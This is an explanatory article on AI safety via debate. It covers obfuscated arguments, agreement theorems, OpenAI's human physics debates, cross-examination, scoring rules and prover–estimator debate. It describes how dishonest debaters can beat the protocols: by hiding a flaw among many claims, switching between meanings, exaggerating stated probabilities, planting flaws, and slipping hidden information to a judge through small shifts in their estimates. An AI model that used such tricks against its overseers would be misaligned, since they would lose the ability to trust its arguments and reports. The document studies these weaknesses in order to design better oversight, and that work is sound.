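With two signals, a designer could stop Alice from conceding by setting the penalty for conceding, *c*, at 0.6 or more. Here, if the penalty is anything less than a full loss, Bob can add splits until conceding is her best move. If it equals a full loss, she keeps arguing, but after ten splits the judge still rules for Bob 1,023 times out of 1,024.

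Each extra split adds only a few sentences to Bob's work, since he writes out only the claims that the debate reaches, but it doubles the number of places where Alice might have to look for the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines the problem as one where the dishonest side can use a strategy that takes little computation to leave the honest side with an intractable problem. Li and colleagues note that the paper's protocol avoids this for questions that break down into sufficiently stable sub-questions.

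Alice usually doesn't concede too early, because further rounds would almost never reach the false claim. The judge still gets the wrong answer even though one debater knew the right one, and a longer debate would not fix that. But conceding is premature if Alice has an argument of her own that the judge can follow. With RSA-2048, for example, she can offer her proof that the test works.

### Why the judge can't simply reject such arguments

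Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics problems, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%.

Differences of that size are hard to judge and can decide the outcome. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are, compared with 29% if each is 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

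Checking a few steps at random is enough when a few mistakes wouldn't change an argument's conclusion. If a false conclusion requires a tenth of the steps to be wrong, 30 random checks will find an error about 96% of the time. If one wrong step in 1,024 can make the conclusion false, they will find it about 3% of the time.

A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often rests on experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach makes things messy, and a debate is a poor way to check that feeling.

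Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. This works only if the arguments are short enough to write down, which limits debate to the complexity class MA. This class contains questions where a judge can quickly check a proof of manageable length with the help of random choices. For debaters with unlimited computing power, later rules had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a proof can be exponentially long. Limited computation therefore removes much of the advantage debate was supposed to have over reading a proof.

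It is less certain how often real debaters could exploit the weakness. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had constructed a number of examples and judged by eye that these would work. She thought she might notice something fishy in an argument about mechanics, but not in one about quantum physics.

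### How long agreement takes

If limited computation can leave Alice unable to find an error, perhaps it can also stop her and Bob from reaching the agreement that Aumann's theorem predicts. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that agreeing doesn't take an absurdly long conversation, though he had guessed that it might when he began the work.

Two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) = 1,000 messages to bring their probability estimates within 10 percentage points of each other (ε = 0.1) nine times out of ten (δ = 0.1), regardless of how many facts each knows.

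The proof tracks the average of a person's squared estimate over all the states, weighted by the prior. When Alice states her estimate and Bob updates on it, his average is higher than hers by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. As long as they differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message therefore raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so they can disagree this much for at most 1/(δε²) messages. In the nine-state example, the average is 2/27 for Alice's opening estimate, 3/27 for Bob's reply and 4/27 for Alice's next estimate, and then it stops rising because they agree.

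The debaters can describe their estimates as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving exact numbers. Each estimate is compared with that of an imaginary onlooker who has heard the conversation but has no private evidence. The number of messages then grows at the same rate, though the guaranteed limit is a few thousand times higher.

Working out what to say is much harder. Aaronson lets each person sample states that fit their own evidence or the other's. Alice samples situations Bob might be in, then situations he might think she is in, and so on, with one layer for each message. Both add random noise to their messages to hide small sampling errors. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even if ε and δ are both one half, which is barely agreement, the method can need more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits.

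Aaronson still concluded that complexity isn't a fundamental barrier to agreement. He argued that the first method found for a problem is often inefficient. His own has to generate huge numbers of possibilities and discard most of them, while real people can probably imagine directly what someone would think after a given conversation. He concluded that the weak point in Aumann's theorem is the assumption of a common prior. But different priors explain disagreement least well when the debaters are two copies of one network.

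But his result doesn't cover Alice's ignorance about RSA-2048. He assumed that each person can work out the disputed quantity, at least to a good approximation, from a full description of the state. Whether the smaller prime factor is below X is the same in every state, and Alice can't work it out.

Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) deals more directly with errors in reasoning. It considers two agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates pass some simple consistency tests, they can knowingly disagree about a question only when they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. That average is the same in every state of the world, so private evidence about the world can't explain the dispute.

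Limited computation therefore provides a way around the theorem, but a narrow one. If Alice keeps disagreeing with Bob, she must be prepared to claim that his reasoning is less accurate than he thinks, or that hers is more accurate than he thinks. This is easier to defend when Bob is a different model. If he is a copy of her, she needs a particular reason, such as having spent longer on the problem.

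### Calibration instead of full rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) derives Aaronson's limit on messages from much weaker assumptions. In its setting, a person and a prediction model discuss a new question every day, such as how a patient will fare, and learn the answer when the discussion ends. They don't need a common prior or have to do Bayesian calculations. They only have to be *conversation-calibrated*. If Bob has just said 30% and Alice replies 60%, the event must happen on 60% of the days when they say those numbers at that point in the conversation. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers.

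To see why this leads to agreement, suppose that on days when Bob says 30%, Alice replies 60% half the time and 0% the other half. The event then happens on 30% of those days. Bob's average squared error is 0.21 and Alice's is 0.12. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point gap between them. A calibrated reply that differs from the last estimate is therefore more accurate, and since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't continue forever. Over a long enough run of days, Alice and Bob come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days.

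If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, the limit is 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 when they exchange numbers. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any prediction model into one that stays conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. For parties who can practise like this, limited computation does not justify lasting disagreement. Longer conversations also bring larger gains in accuracy, so these parties have good reason to keep talking while their estimates differ.

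The method depends on finding out the right answer after every conversation, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Designers could train debaters on questions with known answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their calibration would carry over to harder ones. Collina and colleagues also intend the method for parties who act in good faith, and a debater rewarded for winning may do better by overstating its confidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) notes that even in the intended setting, agreement results of this kind don't show whether the parties have combined what they know.

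### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out what it costs to do without a common prior. If *N* perfectly rational agents discuss *M* questions, each with at most *D* possible states, they need a number of messages on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term comes from constructing a common prior, and Aaronson's limit has no such term. Even for two agents and one question, this term grows in proportion to the number of states, *D*. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, *D* is about 10³⁰, and the conversation could never finish.

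Nayebi also proves lower bounds on how many bits the agents must exchange. For some questions, every method needs at least about *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. That is very little for two debaters and one question, but it adds up when many agents have to agree about many things. A stronger bound applies to methods in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single message shifts the odds by more than a limited factor. In the worst case, these methods need a number of bits that grows with *D* multiplied by the distance between the priors. That distance should be small for two copies of one network, so they could need far fewer bits to agree than two different models would.

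The upper limit seems too strong in one respect. It holds only if, while people disagree, every stretch of conversation rules out some state for at least one of them. In the auditor example, Alice and Bob still disagreed when neither could rule out anything more. More messages would not help them unless one was willing to change their prior.

When Nayebi also limits the agents' computing power, he estimates that two agents who already share a prior would need roughly 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps even to agree within one half, half of the time. By comparison, he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 5 × 10⁷⁹. Like Aaronson's figure, this estimate is for one method of sampling, so it doesn't prove that agreement has to take that many steps. He does show that any method of this type can need a huge number of samples when the agents' priors differ only about something very rare.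 If the distance between the priors is one in a million, the agents may have to draw on the order of a million samples before they start talking.

### Agreement does not find the flaw

So two debaters can't blame a lasting disagreement on a lack of time to talk. They might say that their priors differ, that one of them reasons less accurately than the other believes, or that the calculations are too hard. But nobody has shown that the calculations must take as much computation as the known methods require.

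None of this helps Alice with Bob's 1,024 claims, because she and Bob don't disagree about them. In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is. Both would give each claim a probability of 99.9%, so they already agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, before the debate starts. Bob argues for the conclusion only because he is rewarded for winning. If they exchanged probabilities until they agreed, the judge would get 1,024 figures of 99.9% and no indication of which claim to reject.

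A judge who could see both debaters' probabilities for the conclusion itself would learn that it was false. But Bob has no reason to reveal his, and the judge can't take Alice's on trust. Alice has no way to turn what she knows into something the judge can check, and agreement theorems don't address this problem.

Most theoretical work on debate represents limited rationality as a limit on computing time. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether other models of limited rationality would lead debaters to different equilibria, and suggests behavioural economics as one source of ideas. The choice of model could affect when a debater concedes. For instance, a debater who is penalised for each step of thought might stop searching for Bob's false claim long before reaching their computing limit.

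## OpenAI's physics debates: objections, cross-examination and stakes

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments by watching people debate. In the second half of 2019, their small team at OpenAI, which also included Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, had people argue and judge in place of AI systems. *Writeup* set out the resulting rules in February 2020. Under these rules, a debater could accept a single objection without losing the debate, and could question the opponent outside the main exchange. By the end of that year, the team had added fees for continuing and a way to score probabilities. Each change affects when a debater should concede.

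### Physics questions for a lay judge

The team reasoned that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and that training an AI system on the same standard creates the same incentive. If two competing physicists could lead a lay judge to the truth, similar rules might work for AI.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the problem argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and stayed honest, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

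In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether an answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question, which gained time and changed the subject.

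The team had planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything, or after reading a single explanation. They chose the 90% target instead because they wanted an advantage for honesty that everyone involved could see. Later researchers returned to the comparison. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* records what judges believe beforehand, because judges who reach a correct verdict may already have known the answer.

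By August 2020, Barnes was recruiting skilled deceivers to try to beat trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). The judges now had five minutes to decide the final round. According to *Debate update*, to qualify they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions in a screening test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

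### Cede or challenge

The 2020 rules broke the debate into rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each argument, including the statement it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater decides whether to cede or challenge each objection. A ceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
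4. If any challenged objections remain, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the latest round.

Step 4, the recursion, lets the judge rule on one narrow point, but it means that challenging an objection stakes the entire debate on it. The rules did not specify who chooses the objection, so the team took the cautious option of letting the dishonest debater choose.

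That gives an honest debater a reason to cede weak points. Suppose Bob raises three objections against Alice, and his chances of winning a further round on them are 5%, 10% and 45%. If she challenges all three, he will choose the third for that round. If she cedes the third and challenges the other two, his best chance falls to 10%, but the judge will hold the ceded objection against her.

### What a ceded objection tells the judge

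The team told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so the judges could treat anything both sides agreed on as true. When a debate ended with every objection ceded, the team also told judges to assume that each objection would more likely than not have succeeded.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater who currently has a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if that gives her a better chance of winning than ceding it would.

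Say Bob finds an objection that he would win 15% of the time. If Alice challenges it, her chance of winning is 85%. If she cedes it and Bob's chance rises only to 12%, hers is 88%, so she cedes. She still thinks the objection is 85% likely to fail, but the judge is told that it would probably have succeeded.

In the game with two signals, the designer chose the penalty for conceding. Here the penalty depends on what the judge infers from the concession, which should in turn depend on when debaters concede. If the judge followed the instruction, so that conceding raised Bob's chance to 40%, Alice would challenge the same objection.

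The circle can have a consistent solution. Call an objection sound if it would win a further round, and suppose that after Alice cedes one, Bob's chance of winning is half the probability that the judge thinks it sound. Suppose also that the chance of winning a further round is spread evenly from 10% to 100% across Bob's objections. Alice then cedes any objection that Bob would win more than a third of the time. On average, two-thirds of the objections she cedes are sound, so a judge who knows this gives Bob a one-third chance, which matches the threshold at which she cedes.

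The instruction is right in that case. But if Bob's objections each have only a 10% to 40% chance of being sound, Alice concedes those above about 13%, and only 27% of the conceded objections are sound. So the judge can't interpret a concession without some idea of how good Bob's objections usually are. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein start from the similar observation that people in a debate often mean more than they literally say.

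### Questioning an earlier copy

Short claims are easy to judge but hard to make precise. In one of the team's examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. He claims that five are no larger than 10, and that two of those five lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim about two primes is correct, but he has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7. He can defend each part of his argument by choosing the meaning that suits it.

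Cross-examination stops the dishonest debater from switching between meanings. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy can't see the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. In this example, it answers that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater can then attack the claim that there are two primes in the range. If the copy had included 5, she would have attacked the addition instead.

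Saving a copy is easy with a language model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that running the same model with earlier debate messages removed from its input is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the technique as erasing the opponent's memory and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

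The physics debates had the same difficulty in a less obvious form. One dishonest debater argued that when the air in a floating iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and air together, which don't push aside more water, or the ice alone, which does, but without making the water spill. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this in the space they had. With cross-examination, they could ask which meaning the opponent intended and attack the step that failed under that meaning.

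A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If copies of Bob say "ice and air" 60% of the time and "only ice" 40% of the time, ten questions will produce both answers more than 99% of the time, so Bob has to commit to one meaning or risk being caught in a contradiction.

Cross-examination helps a debater who knows less than her opponent. In the game with two signals, Alice's confidence fell to 21% because she knew only that a well-informed opponent had challenged her. If she can question Bob, she can find out the reason for his challenge and check it against the rest of his case. In the example with two random bits, she would ask for his bit rather than his probability. A good answer may still persuade her that she is wrong, but the judge then has Bob's evidence as well as her concession.

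Cross-examination detects contradictions rather than falsehoods, though. If Bob has read a private document and every copy of him misreports it the same way, questioning alone won't expose him. The judge needs some way to check the document.

Cross-examination can also hurt honest debaters who answer inconsistently. If 5% of Alice's copies give a mistaken answer, Bob has a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer in ten attempts, and he chooses which answers the judge sees. If Alice is 60% sure of something, she should say "60%", because if she always answers yes or no, her copies may contradict each other even though none of them is lying.

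Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed substitutes for saved copies when the debaters were human. One was to go back to the earlier round whenever an answer surprised the questioner, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there. Another, which they had not tested, used teams of two. Bob's partner would answer the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner would then see both Bob's answer and his partner's, and Alice's team would win if she guessed correctly which was the partner's.

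A commenter pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time. A team with less than an even chance of winning should therefore make this challenge even if it suspects nothing. The commenter concluded that an unfounded challenge should have almost no chance of success.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, debate can settle many more problems with cross-examination than without it. Suppose Bob claims to know the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the computer's memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. Alice wants him to say what the memory contained halfway through, so that she can attack whichever half is wrong, but Bob can only describe it vaguely. After they split the computation this way a couple of times, one interpretation of his description may fit the first half and another the second, even though no interpretation fits both.

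With cross-examination, Alice can ask a copy of Bob, taken from the start of the debate, about any single bit of the memory. If the copies answer consistently, Bob is as committed as if he had written out the whole computation. After 100 splits, one step is left, and it involves few enough bits for the judge to read. Cross-examination thus extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, where a proof of the right answer may be exponentially long.

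The argument assumes that Alice can predict Bob's answers. There are far too many bits to ask about one by one, so she needs those predictions to know where to look. Barnes and colleagues justified this by assuming that the debaters are copies that know everything the other knows. That assumption fails if Bob is better informed. Alice can still ask him what he means by "the iceberg", but she can't search a huge argument that depends on facts only he has.

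The case for debate relies on the game having an equilibrium, and it is also unclear whether debates with cross-examination have one. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which may be a copy of itself, but its own copies have to give matching answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team always plays rock, the other team learns to play paper. If teammates choose at random and can't coordinate in secret, they play different moves two-thirds of the time. Barnes and colleagues thought that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium for the same reason, and that training might become unstable.

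Questioning also can't reveal a flaw that neither debater knows about. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that an argument using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, led to the wrong answer. She couldn't say which step was wrong, and a copy of her opponent would not have known either.

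Brown-Cohen and colleagues used cross-examination to prove a more modest result for debaters with limited computing time. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This works for any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. An honest debater needs little more time than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a similar method to show that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's size.

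Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people using a trained model trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, without asking a human judge. If Bob stays silent about a real error because he is unsure of it, nobody else will look for it. Training doesn't encourage that caution, because Alice wins if Bob never objects to a computation that supports her. When he thinks her answer is wrong, even a doubtful objection gives him a better chance of winning than silence.

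Bob does have reason to ignore small errors. In a version for uncertain judgements, Alice might say that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%, so Bob loses if he objects to a small error.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how Alice could exploit this tolerance. By shifting many of her estimates slightly, she can pass the judge information unrelated to the question and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob would be right to let each individual error pass, so the paper suggests giving him a way to challenge a persistent pattern of errors.

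### Scoring stated probabilities

Debaters who state probabilities need a scoring system that doesn't punish accuracy. *Debate update* gives the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and rewards whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training that rewards wins would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

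The team replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. They compared the logarithms of the probabilities that the debaters gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. When the claim is true, Alice loses

ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98) = 0.020 nats

and when it is false, she gains

ln(0.02 ÷ 0.0001) = 5.30 nats

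Her average gain is therefore

0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.086 nats per claim

Almost all of this comes from rare cases. Alice needs 35 independent claims of this kind to have a better than even chance that at least one is false, and until then she is behind. A training run that includes only a few such claims could easily reward exaggeration.

The rule also depends on the judge finding the errors. Suppose the judge accepts every true claim but recognises only some of the false ones. Alice still comes out ahead if the judge recognises at least 19% of them. But a judge who recognises half will reject 1% of all claims, so Alice gets the best expected score by saying 99%. The rule rewards her for predicting the verdict, which is the same as stating her belief only if the judge is always right.

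Another adjustment deals with claims that depend on each other. Suppose Bob needs both A and B to be true. Alice knows that exactly one of them is, but not which. If she gives each 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. So the rules require her to give the second probability assuming that Bob's earlier answer was correct. Alice gives A 50%, and gives B 0% if A is true. The judge can now see that she rules out the combination, and she doesn't have to pretend to know which claim is false.

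### Paying to continue

The remaining change, recursion payments, was meant to stop debates from going in circles. If the debater who chooses the next topic is picked at random, a dishonest debater can raise the same question whenever it is their turn, and the debate may never reach a point the judge can check. With recursion payments, each debater says at the end of a round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose it.

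The idea came up again in 2026 in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. The post discusses AI critics that learn to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody can answer. A commenter who works on AI debate suggested recursion payments, which would let the other side buy another round to reply. In the setup under discussion, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, and the commenter also thought that conceding made no sense there unless the rules rewarded it.

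An optional fee turns the next round into a bet. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Let *v* be Alice's chance of winning if the debate stops now. If it continues, she thinks her chance of winning is *p*, and Bob thinks her chance is *r*. With a fee of *f*, Alice is willing to pay if

2(*p* − *v*) > *f*

and Bob is willing to pay if

2(*v* − *r*) > *f*

Both conditions can hold only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than *f*. By the no-trade theorem, debaters with a common prior can't have common knowledge that both expect to gain. Both might offer to pay at first, just as Alice and Bob both accepted the bet on the harvest, but each should then treat the other's offer as evidence that they are less likely to gain.

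This alone doesn't end the debate, because only one debater has to pay for it to continue. If Alice has a 60% chance of winning now and both debaters expect another round to raise it to 70%, she will pay any fee below 0.2. The debate stops when neither debater expects to gain more than the fee from another round.

A debate can stop too early, just when the next round would be most useful to the judge. Suppose the debaters and the judge all think Alice's claim is 60% likely to be true, another round would settle the matter, and the payoffs depend on the judge's final probability. If the debate stops, Alice gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If it continues, she gets 1 with a probability of 60% and −1 with a probability of 40%, which is also 0.2 on average. Bob expects −0.2 either way. Since neither gains on average from continuing, neither will pay even a tiny fee for another round, and the judge remains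 only 60% sure.

A winner-takes-all verdict prevents this, because the side that is behind keeps the debate going. If a judge who is 60% sure that Alice is right has to name a winner now, the judge will choose Alice and Bob will get −1. Bob expects −0.2 if the debate continues, so he will accept a penalty of up to 0.8 for another round.

But the scoring rule for probabilities removes that pressure. If both debaters say 98%, their scores will be equal whether the claim is true or false, so neither gains by having the judge check it. If Alice sincerely says 98% and Bob 99.99%, each expects to gain from a check, Alice by 0.086 nats and Bob by 0.020. If requesting a check carries a fee of 0.05 nats, Alice will request one and Bob won't.

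Debaters with a common prior should treat each other's figures as evidence when they think the other is sincere. If Bob's figure moves Alice from 98% to 99%, she expects to gain only 0.036 nats, which is less than the fee, so she lets the claim stand. If Bob was exaggerating, the judge doesn't check him because Alice wrongly moved by one percentage point. A designer could make the first few rounds free so that the judge hears more before either debater has to decide whether to pay, but this would give a dishonest debater some room to repeat himself.

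## Prover–estimator debate and its 2026 successor

Under the rules of OpenAI's physics debates, a debater who faced an objection had to concede the point or stake the whole debate on it. Prover–estimator debate removes this choice for one side. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely he thinks each claim is, so when he doubts one, he lowers his probability instead of having to concede or stake the debate on it.

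Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to handle obfuscated arguments. In earlier forms of recursive debate, the debater who attacked an argument had to say which part was wrong, and usually lost if they couldn't. In the new protocol, the debater who makes the argument has to say which of the opponent's doubts is wrong.

### Steps and payments

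*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, and these steps follow the revised version:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability. Alice has a chance of a small opening payment, equal to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
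3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A consistency check compares the probability that these new figures imply for the claim with the one Bob gave before. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the opposite one. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which replaces the main claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
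6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true. Alice gains or loses in the same way, with the judge's verdict in place of Bob's new figures.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, from each stage to the next. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the opening payment is 1/16, at most 1/4 can change hands in the consistency check, and at most 1 can change hands at the judge's verdict.

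Suppose an obfuscated argument has four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Alice says that the conclusion is true. Bob knows it is false and gives it 0%, so she gets no opening payment. He then says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which puts each sub-claim at 75%. This is consistent with his 0%, so the consistency check yields nothing. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 75% is too low. She has a 3/4 chance of gaining 0.25 and a 1/4 chance of losing 0.75, so her expected gain is zero. Saying "too high" would also give her zero on average. If she had admitted that the conclusion was false, she would have received 1/16.

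Suppose that the conclusion and all four sub-claims are true, but Bob gives the same figures as before. Alice again says that 75% is too low, and this time the judge always agrees, so she gains 0.25. If Bob tries to avoid this by giving every sub-claim 100%, he contradicts his earlier 0%, and she gains 0.25 from the consistency check instead. If he had honestly said 100% at the start, he would have lost only 1/16.

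Bob's incentive to be honest disappears if the argument has too many parts that all have to be right:

| Conclusion | Sub-claims it needs | Bob's estimates | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 100%, then 100% each | 0.0625 |
| True | 4 | 0%, then 75% each | 0.25 |
| False, flaw hidden | 4 | 0%, then 75% each | 0 |
| True | 100 | 0%, then 99% each | 0.01 |
| False, flaw hidden | 100 | 0%, then 99% each | 0 |

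With 100 sub-claims, Bob can call a true conclusion certainly false and be wrong about each sub-claim by only one percentage point. He loses 0.01 by doing this, less than the 0.0625 he would lose by being honest. Alice gets almost as little from a valid argument as from an obfuscated one. If Bob treats every long argument this way, she would get 0.0625 just for answering "false". By giving that answer, she would give up a true claim that she never doubted and could prove.

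### Stability and what the theorem guarantees

The protocol therefore needs arguments that tolerate small chances of error in their sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires all *q* sub-claims to be true, the smallest ρ that works is *q*, but if it requires only some of them, ρ can stay small however many there are.

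The designer chooses ρ in advance. A larger ρ allows more delicate arguments but makes the opening payment smaller. If the debate goes through *d* levels of splitting, the opening payment is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and *d* = 3.

The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice can expect at least the opening payment, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly the opening payment times the share of questions she answers correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument gains her nothing on average.

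To achieve this, Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth with any test she can run. He doesn't have to know which sub-claims are true. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that tells his probabilities apart from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. The result resembles the conversation calibration of Collina and colleagues, because Bob's probabilities have to be right on average over the cases where Alice might challenge them.

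Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but training would still have to find him. The extra computation is moderate if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time, but the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten.

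Together, the two parts make honesty a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays the best reply to it. In practice, a developer would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

At such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. This result has two strict conditions: Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim, and her arguments must be stable. Each condition can fail on at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one question in 25,600.

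If the conditions fail, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold. A developer could therefore tell from the payoffs that training had gone wrong, which wasn't possible in the simpler game with a penalty for conceding.

### What if the prover knows more?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. A commenter there asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't.

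In the example with four sub-claims, Bob gives each sub-claim 75%. Alice would pick the one she knows to be false, say that 75% is too high, and gain 0.75. This is twelve times the reward for honesty, and she would get it by lying about the conclusion and then pointing out a flaw she had planted.

Irving replied that the protocol is for debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. Bob has to know what Alice knows, perhaps because he can see her reasoning. He no longer has to find flaws that nobody can find, but Irving expected that a stronger or very different prover could still make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

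Another commenter asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as one who rates every pleasant-sounding claim as probable. Alice writes and picks the sub-claims, so she could force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called this a big issue and thought other protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error.

### Honest arguments of the same shape

Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that stability was "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but replied that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem was. She said one could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem posed in *Debate update* was how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples given there.

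As she understood it, the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

Irving agreed with her main comment. The forum post had left open whether most questions have stable arguments. The revised paper says that some problems will be impossible to judge accurately even when both debaters know the answer.

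Barnes saw two ways forward. One was a protocol that distinguishes arguments by whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. They could do so in the proof of the primality test, but not in the search for factors of RSA-2048. The other was for honest debaters to look for a short, stable argument, which they might usually be able to find. She thought the honest side in the physics debates could perhaps have made more use of independent lines of evidence.

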